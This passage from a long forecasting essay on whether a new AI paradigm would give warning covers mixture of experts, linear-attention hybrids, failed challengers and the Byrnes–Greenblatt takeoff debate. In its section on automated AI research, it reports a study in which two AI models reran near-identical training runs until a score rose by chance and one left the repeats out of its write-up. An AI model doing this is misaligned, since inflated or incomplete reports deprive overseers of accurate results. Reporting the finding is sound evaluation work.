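The forecast was fragile because its exponent contains the ratio of two small numbers, *b* and *c*. For the best method, the published values are −0.108 for *b* and 0.009 for *c*. Any value of *c* from 0.0085 to just under 0.0095 rounds to 0.009, and across that range the cutoff falls from about 5 trillion parameters to about 230 billion. The team had also trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A network with 937 billion parameters would have had 0.14 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule, published a month later, is about 20. Jordan Hoffmann, who led the Chinchilla work, was one of Clark's coauthors.

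Clark and colleagues were more careful than some later accounts of their work suggest. They warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably rise as that number grew. Although they wrongly forecast a limit on mixtures of experts, which went on to succeed, they urged developers to adopt the method more quickly and recommended it for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters.

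Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) reversed the forecast in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments, varying the length of training and splitting the experts into smaller ones. They estimated that, with the best settings for each budget, a dense transformer would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much at 10^25 FLOP. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation too.

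They blame the failed forecast on the fixed number of tokens. They argue that as models grow without more data, both dense and mixture-of-experts models become badly undertrained, and dense models then do better. That is plausible, but their own fitted constants don't reproduce it, because with training fixed at 130 billion tokens, mixture-of-experts models stay ahead at every size under their formulas. Clark's unstable exponent may therefore have contributed as much to the failed forecast as the fixed number of tokens.

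Developers adopted mixtures of experts before researchers had settled the theory. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists such models from several companies, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and MiniMax-M2. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, also tested the value of smaller experts by comparing two models with the same total and active parameters and the same 500 billion training tokens. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, using 8 of 128 small experts instead of 2 of 32 large ones raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1 percent but made much less difference on several other tests.

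The current paradigm absorbed mixture-of-experts, but it remains unclear whether the advantage grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that in some conditions, adding experts mainly improves the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

### State-space models and MiniMax's reversal

Linear attention appeared in June 2020. Like the state-space models described earlier, it replaces full attention with a running summary of the text, so the computation per token stays about the same however long the text gets. In late 2021 a state-space model called S4 did unusually well on a set of artificial tasks with very long inputs. The sign that most people noticed came in December 2023, when the developers of Mamba reported that a model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Four months later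 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers that performed about as well as good open models.

Hybrids have since become common, while pure versions remain rare. Of the 101 models in Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 22 have recurrent or linear-attention layers, and 21 of those also use full or sparse attention. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, which has no much larger successor in the collection despite the good scaling results described earlier. (Raschka counts individual models, so a company that releases several versions of one design appears several times.)

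The most common hybrid has about three layers that need less compute, such as linear-attention or Mamba layers, for each full-attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3.5 model has 45 linear-attention layers and 15 full-attention layers, and that Nvidia's 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 54 Mamba layers and 10 attention layers. One reason to keep some full attention may be that the two kinds of layer do different jobs. In the hybrids that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined, linear attention helped determine what information to look for, and full attention then retrieved it from the earlier text.

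MiniMax switched from a hybrid to full attention in 2025. In January it released a hybrid with 456 billion parameters in which seven of every eight attention layers were linear. Its M2 model, released in October, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained that its small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and a test of long documents, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in larger models.

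Linear attention also had practical problems. It was more sensitive to the low-precision arithmetic used to save memory, and it did not yet work well with prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax said that the software needed to achieve this saving in practice was much less mature.

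MiniMax also tried another hybrid design in which some layers process only nearby text. According to Raschka, this hybrid and full attention both scored 99 on tests with 32,000 tokens. A difference appeared only with longer texts. On a word-counting task with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid scored 72.

Many people online took MiniMax's M2 as proof that more efficient forms of attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose own team was building hybrids, objected within days that MiniMax had not said that. MiniMax had written that it was still working on these methods and expected their benefits to grow as texts got longer.

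The next models confirmed this, though not in the way Mamba's supporters had hoped. MiniMax's M3 uses sparse attention, in which a first pass that takes little compute selects the most relevant earlier text, and the model then applies ordinary attention only to that text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with full attention in a model of 109 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, and the sparse version needed 28 times less attention compute per token with a million tokens of text. The team chose this approach partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware.

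Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made linear attention work at a much larger scale. Its K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model when it appeared in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot had to write new software for prefix caching, one of the problems MiniMax had listed nine months earlier. K3 still trailed the best closed models. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from all its changes since K2 combined, so linear attention's own contribution is unknown.

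Outsiders could therefore easily have misjudged this challenger twice, first in late 2023 by expecting Mamba to replace attention, and again in late 2025 by concluding that linear attention had no future at scale. Some recent models, such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, combine linear attention with sparse attention, so the choice between MiniMax's approach and Moonshot's may also be temporary.

### Challengers that faded or stayed small

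Capsule networks came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, who had long argued that convolutional networks throw away information about how the parts of an object fit together. A capsule is a small group of neurons that represents one part along with properties such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts "vote" on which larger object the parts belong to. In October 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported that a capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent on handwritten digits, among the best results for a single network, and was unusually good at separating overlapping digits.

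The same paper also reported a weak result on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6 percent, while the best convolutional networks were below 4 percent. The researchers suggested that capsules did worse because they tend to model everything in an image, including cluttered backgrounds. A later version did very well on images of toys, and another roughly matched an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 in 2020. But capsule networks never became competitive on ImageNet, and interest in them declined.

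Hardware may have been part of the problem. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks were hard to run efficiently on chips and software optimised for standard networks, so Hinton's idea may not have had a fair chance. But engineers have since written fast software for other methods with awkward computations, including Mamba, once their results looked good enough.

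Numenta's attempt to copy the cortex has lasted much longer. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, set out a theory of the brain in the 2004 book *On Intelligence* and cofounded Numenta in 2005. An early program recognised simple line drawings even when they were distorted. In 2016 Numenta reported that its method predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as an LSTM and adapted faster when the pattern changed. The method also did well at spotting unusual events in streams of data, although Numenta had designed the main benchmark.

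Numenta never showed that its cortical models could compete on large collections of photographs or on general language. It later sold software that ran ordinary transformers faster, using what it had learned about networks in which few neurons are active. A separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, continues the original work. Its system, Monty, learns objects by moving a sensor over them, and has recognised 77 household items in simulation. This is still a small-scale result twenty-two years after the book, though it doesn't rule out a better theory of the cortex.

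Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, are the clearest case of a method whose error fell steeply with size in early results but which did not overtake ordinary networks. An ordinary network has adjustable connection strengths and a fixed function at each neuron. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for each connection. In April 2024 Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues reported that on some mathematical functions a KAN's error fell in proportion to the number of parameters to the power −4, much faster than an ordinary network's. On one equation, a KAN was 100 times as accurate as an ordinary network with 100 times as many parameters. The paper attracted a great deal of attention within days.

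Less than three months later, a team at the National University of Singapore compared KANs with ordinary networks, using equal parameters and equal computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, text, sound and standard machine-learning datasets. KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas, and giving an ordinary network the same kind of flexible curve removed most of that advantage. The steep exponent had depended on smooth functions that can be broken cleanly into simple parts, and photographs and sentences can't be broken down that way. KANs still have uses in science, where researchers like being able to read off the formula a network has learned.

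A careful reader could have discounted capsules on the first day and KANs within a few months by checking their results on a harder, standard task. By the same test, the reader would also have rejected the diffusion models of 2015, whose images were far from the best at the time.

### Comparing the lead times

The table lists replacements first, then challengers that the incumbent absorbed, and finally those that faded or stayed small.

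| Challenger | First small-scale result | First outside sign | First result at competitive scale | Wide adoption | Lead time or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in speech | December 2009 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 2012 | 20 months |
| Deep networks in images | 2010 | August 2011 | October 2012 | 2013–2014 | 14 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | June 2017 | 2018–2020 | None |
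| Diffusion image models | March 2015 | July 2019 | May 2021 | 2022 | 22 months |
| Reasoning models | March 2022 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 2025 | 10 months |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | January 2017 | January 2021 | 2024–2025 | Absorbed |
| State-space and linear-attention models | June 2020 | December 2023 | March 2024, as a hybrid | 2025–2026, as hybrids | Absorbed |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | October 2017 | None | None | Faded |
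| Numenta's cortical models | 2005 | 2004 | None | None | Stayed small |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | April 2024 | April 2024 | None | None | Stayed small |

Three of the five winners had an outside sign at least a year before they passed the incumbent. That share changes easily with the choice of dates and cases. Dating diffusion's first sign to June 2020 lowers it to two of five. Counting the transformer's success outside translation, and treating DeepMind's 2022 paper as the first sign of reasoning models, raises it to five of five. Leaving out reasoning models, because they still use the transformer, gives three of four.

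Five cases would be weak evidence about the next one, even if their dates were beyond dispute. If each overtaking had the same independent chance of coming with a year's notice, three out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The cases also aren't independent, because Hinton's group was behind the breakthroughs in both speech and images, and faster graphics processors helped both.

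The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Every challenger in the table impressed people early on, so the table cannot show how often a paradigm is overtaken without early signs. It also includes only failures famous enough to be remembered. Half the challengers in the table won, but the systematic re-tests described earlier suggest that far fewer promising ideas do. Adding a hundred forgotten methods would greatly raise the false-alarm rate but leave the five lead times unchanged.

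Hindsight also affects the dates. Song and Ermon's 2019 result is easy to pick out now because diffusion won. An observer at the time would have seen it among many other new ways of generating images, with no table to show which one mattered.

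## How much warning there would be

Outsiders had between zero and 22 months' notice of the five winning methods in the histories above. The next one may not follow that pattern, because developers now have enormous computers and could try a promising method on them almost at once. Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagree sharply about how much warning to expect, but both base their forecasts mainly on how the next change would work.

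### The case for almost no warning

*Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in June 2025 and added to in July 2026, makes a forecast about one kind of challenger, AI that learns as the brain does. It starts from the theory of the cortex described earlier. If one fairly simple algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence, then much of what language model developers do is a laborious substitute for it. People learned to farm, build computers and launch rockets without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes expects the new AI to be similar, so a copy assigned to industrial design would learn the field without being redesigned.

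Byrnes guesses that such a system could train from scratch to human level with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2×10^22. At the chip speed and price assumed in the previous section, 40 chips could do it in about two weeks for $35,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford this.

By the estimate given earlier, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn a method that seems irrelevant into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. A team of 15 would need two years to do 30 person-years of work, and a laboratory that could divide it among 300 people would need about five weeks. Byrnes estimates the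 calendar time at zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would take the system from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week or so.

Byrnes expects so little work at the end because nearly all of it comes before the system is useful. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes capable quickly but has no obvious way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would lack that head start and, like AlphaZero, would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes points to children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a new sign language, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do.

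Byrnes thinks anything that prevented a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would also prevent it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. Once researchers had removed those obstacles, they could make the system larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learned. If the researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers for details.

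Byrnes doesn't expect a product to provide warning either. A team that needs little compute has no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Until late in its development, the method might resemble probabilistic programming today, which wins a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts but attracts little attention. This obscurity could last longer as language models improve, because few people will notice a new method until it does something language models can't.

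This period starts later than the lead time used for the other signs. If much of the relevant work is already public, as Byrnes thinks, an outsider might see the winning method years in advance but would have difficulty telling it from hundreds of methods that lead nowhere. His forecast is compatible with early signs, provided that nearly all of them are false alarms.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt replied in comments on the post that people build bad versions of a technology before good ones. A team that only partly understood the brain's algorithm would need a big computer to run its inefficient system, and big computers are available. Greenblatt therefore expects that somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

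Greenblatt imagines a system that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Using Carlsmith's estimate for a child's first 13 years, that comes to about 4×10^26 FLOP, or roughly four months on 100,000 chips, which the largest developers could run today. Making the system as efficient as a human would take longer. If language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, as one estimate has it, they improved about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take more than seven years.

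Byrnes rejects that comparison in his 2026 addition. He thinks the popular story of a long series of improvements to language models is somewhat misleading. Any truth in it, he thinks, comes from those models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. Gundlach and colleagues give this some support. In their reconstruction, two changes whose benefits grew with scale account for 88 percent of the gains, measured logarithmically. If a few big steps account for most of the gains, a thousandfold gap could close suddenly. But those two changes came five years apart, so even a few big steps can take years.

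Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a half-finished paradigm with language models, so it would first appear as a change in the slope of existing trends. Human brains imitate less than language models do, but a brain-like system might do better if it could also absorb large amounts of good human data. Byrnes doubts this. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to say the same thing in the same context. Giving the person that reflex would probably hinder their understanding. Greenblatt answers that it doesn't matter whether the process is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data make progress through the range of human ability more gradual.

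Past cases support Greenblatt's view here, since developers combined reinforcement learning and recurrent layers with the transformer. But those methods could share a network trained by backpropagation. A system with a different learning rule might be much harder to combine with a language model.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from the game of Go. Byrnes says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little extra to make it far superhuman. Greenblatt measures the gap between those levels in standard deviations of human skill. A skilled player might be 2 above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, which is 3 above the best human. If ten times more compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes very roughly 30 to 300 times more compute.

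The estimate rests partly on one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warns that comparing two moments in the same run can make progress look faster than it is. For AI in general, he expects an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the whole climb would take about 38,000 times more compute.

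How long this would take depends on how much compute the team is already using when its method reaches a skilled human level. A team that got there on 100 chips could get 300 times more compute by renting 30,000 chips, which might take weeks. A team already using the largest cluster in the world would have to wait years for a bigger one. The Go figures therefore suggest a slower transition only if the method first works at a very large scale, and whether it would is disputed.

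Byrnes has suggested another reading, in which language models correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that language models would then automate a good deal of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and that the new paradigm would need vast computing power and a year or two to beat the best humans. This would give far more warning than a scenario in which a small team surprises the world with a few chips.

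Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which must be useful, so a partial copy of the algorithm should do something too. Someone else objected that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not work until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions might work, but expects them to do only what language models can already do.

In the extreme form of Byrnes's scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group gets there. In 2025 Greenblatt, a critic of Byrnes, put the chance of this at about 3 percent. But Greenblatt gave about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks that people working on AI safety somewhat underrate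 sudden change.

### Gradual change and sudden jumps

Much of Greenblatt's reply comes from an older argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have had a large effect because many people are trying to make AI useful. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years would be obvious, since output has normally taken decades to double.

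In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that there are always precursors, but denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. He points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at all, and that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also notes that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet broke the trend in Go performance.

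Yudkowsky adds that the slightly worse AI may not be enough to convince a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. This is the more serious objection for an outside observer, because a precursor can be public without giving a useful warning. Diffusion models, for example, existed in a weaker form for about four years before they attracted much attention.

Christiano's argument is strongest where many well-funded groups compete to make small improvements, because these groups quickly use up the easy gains. Language models fit that description better than a neglected theory of the cortex does. His economic prediction also concerns AI as a whole. Language models alone could make world output double in four years, and that growth would give no warning of a new paradigm.

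AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, searched history for cases in which a technology made many years of progress at once, judged by its previous rate. It found ten that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, these counts don't show how often they happen. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies that could earn enormous profits, though he cites Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions.

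A sudden jump can still come with plenty of warning. Physicists openly discussed fission for years before the first bomb, and crews tried and failed to lay an Atlantic cable in 1857 before one succeeded. Byrnes's prediction requires something rarer, a jump in performance after preparation that is small or easy to overlook.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, as well as causal inference, as an example of how long an idea can take to find. In 2025 he noted that nobody had proved this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He added that even billions of dollars might not have been enough, and that a very hard problem can still have a simple solution.

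The example went out of date on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

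Byrnes is still right that a large reward does not guarantee a quick discovery, since the hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, the last 26 of them with the prize on offer. His doubt about the effect of billions of dollars looks weaker. Companies spent heavily on AI that can do mathematics, and the proof came only six months after a language model first settled a moderately famous open problem. Heavy spending may bring a hard idea within reach quite suddenly. But companies have spent even more on AI itself without finding Byrnes's simple algorithm, which is some evidence that it is very hard to find or doesn't exist.

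So far, the proof doesn't support the hope that hard problems have simple solutions. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Someone may eventually find a short proof, as has happened with other theorems.

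Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. That is hard to reconcile with a model that supplied a crucial idea for the most famous problem in mathematics. The model's contribution makes it more plausible that AI will discover a new paradigm, but it is not evidence about whether the cortex runs on a simple algorithm or how much compute that algorithm would need.

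### How long scaling up would take

Suppose a steeper scaling curve appears in experiments of 10^20 FLOP and the method has to reach 10^26. One way to estimate the lead time is to assume that the challenger's training runs grow at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. A millionfold increase would then take

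$$t = \frac{\ln 10^{6}}{\ln 4.1} \approx 9.8\ \text{years}$$

A challenger would need less time than that because the computers already exist, so the industry wouldn't have to build them as it went along. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the largest run in about 29 days.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which developers would not have to repeat for a new paradigm. If language models stop improving, he expects only "a few months of confusion" before progress resumes.

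A challenger may not need the largest training run. In the worked example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.07, it could match a 10^26 FLOP language model with a fourteenth of the compute, about 7×10^24 FLOP. The big cluster would need two days for this. A startup with 1,000 chips could do it in seven months for about $12 million, without first having to persuade a leading laboratory. But if language models' training compute kept growing 4.1 times a year, a two-year delay would mean the challenger needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match them.

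A new method also needs more than compute. The table gives rough times for the other steps. The figures are guesses where there is no past case to base them on.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team confirms the small result | 2 months | 12 months | The checks of HRM and of diffusion language models |
| A developer commits a large cluster | 1 month | 6 months | Guess |
| Engineers write efficient software | 1 month | 9 months | Slow case: linear attention between MiniMax's M2 and Moonshot's K3 |
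| Medium-sized runs to find good settings | 2 months | 9 months | Guess |
| Full-size training run | 1 month | 10 months | 29 days, or ten times that if the chips run at a tenth of the assumed speed |
| Total | 7 months | 46 months | |

The total runs from about seven months to almost four years, close to Greenblatt's range of six months to a few years. Some new paradigms could take longer. For example, one that learns by acting in simulated worlds would need those worlds to be built first, which FutureSearch estimates would add a year or two.

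The warning could also be much shorter than the total time for all the steps, because teams can do several at once and a laboratory that trusts its own result can skip outside confirmation. Outsiders see only the steps that happen in public. If the first paper came out after a six-month embargo, they would have one month of warning in the fast case.

None of this applies if Byrnes is right that the final training run would take only 2×10^22 FLOP. That is smaller than many experiments laboratories already run, so there would be no scaling-up period to observe. Estimates of lead time therefore depend heavily on how much compute the winning method needs, which is hard to measure with small experiments.

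### Whether AI could find the method itself

AI agents could shorten the warning by finding the new method or by doing some of the work that follows. Owen and Bye (2026) ran a small test of the first possibility for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for training a language model after its main pretraining. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

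Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. It achieved 15 percent when compared at similar running times and without the part of the gain that fell outside the rules. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

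Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, although they had noted in their own records that this would inflate the score. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory using such agents to look for a new paradigm would get many false alarms and would need people to check them.

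Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully match it, so carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. This is one task about refining the current paradigm, and discovering a replacement should be much harder. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

Two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also suggest that agents make progress where success is easy to verify but not yet on open-ended questions. The newsletter Import AI expresses strong confidence that AI will keep improving at engineering but calls the evidence thin for big, paradigm-shifting insights. AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

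Agents are already useful for carrying out an idea once someone has it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented estimates of how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

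The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A new paradigm would need a lot of unfamiliar code for running models. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

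Faster engineering would shorten only some of the steps in the table above. If agents cut the time for software and medium-sized runs to a tenth, the slow case would fall from 46 months to about 30, and the fast case from seven months to a little over four. Most of the remaining time would go to getting a second team to confirm the result, deciding to commit a cluster and doing the final run.

The Riemann proof shows how quickly AI can progress when a computer can check the answer. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a new learning method, because a gain in a small experiment may disappear at larger scale. But a rich laboratory could make up for this by testing many ideas. Running each of the 2,030 small-scale winners from the earlier invented example once at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $35 million in rented chips, a small sum for a leading developer.

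Agents might eventually do most of this work without anyone publishing a paper, changing jobs or founding a company. Outsiders would then lose nearly all the signs described so far. For now, the main obstacles are the agents' weak ideas and unreliable reports, and both could improve quickly.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers think the current approach will not be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In a survey for a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

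The result is easy to overread, because someone who thinks scaling alone will fail may expect the solution to be a better memory added to a transformer, which would not be a new paradigm. The respondents also answered before the models of 2026 existed, and some have probably changed their minds since. Larger surveys have mostly asked about dates. In a 2023 survey cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their answer doesn't show what kind of AI they had in mind.

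Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. By this rule, nine years after the transformer, the chance of an equally important advance is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. The rule uses only the time since the last advance, so it is a starting point at best. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually of AI researchers, will shorten the wait. In 2025 Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years and doubted it would take less than five.

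None of these figures estimates lead time, since a paradigm could arrive in 2030 after years of public progress or after none. The Riemann hypothesis also shows how badly well-informed people can misjudge timing. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that any further problem on the prize list would be solved by the end of 2026.
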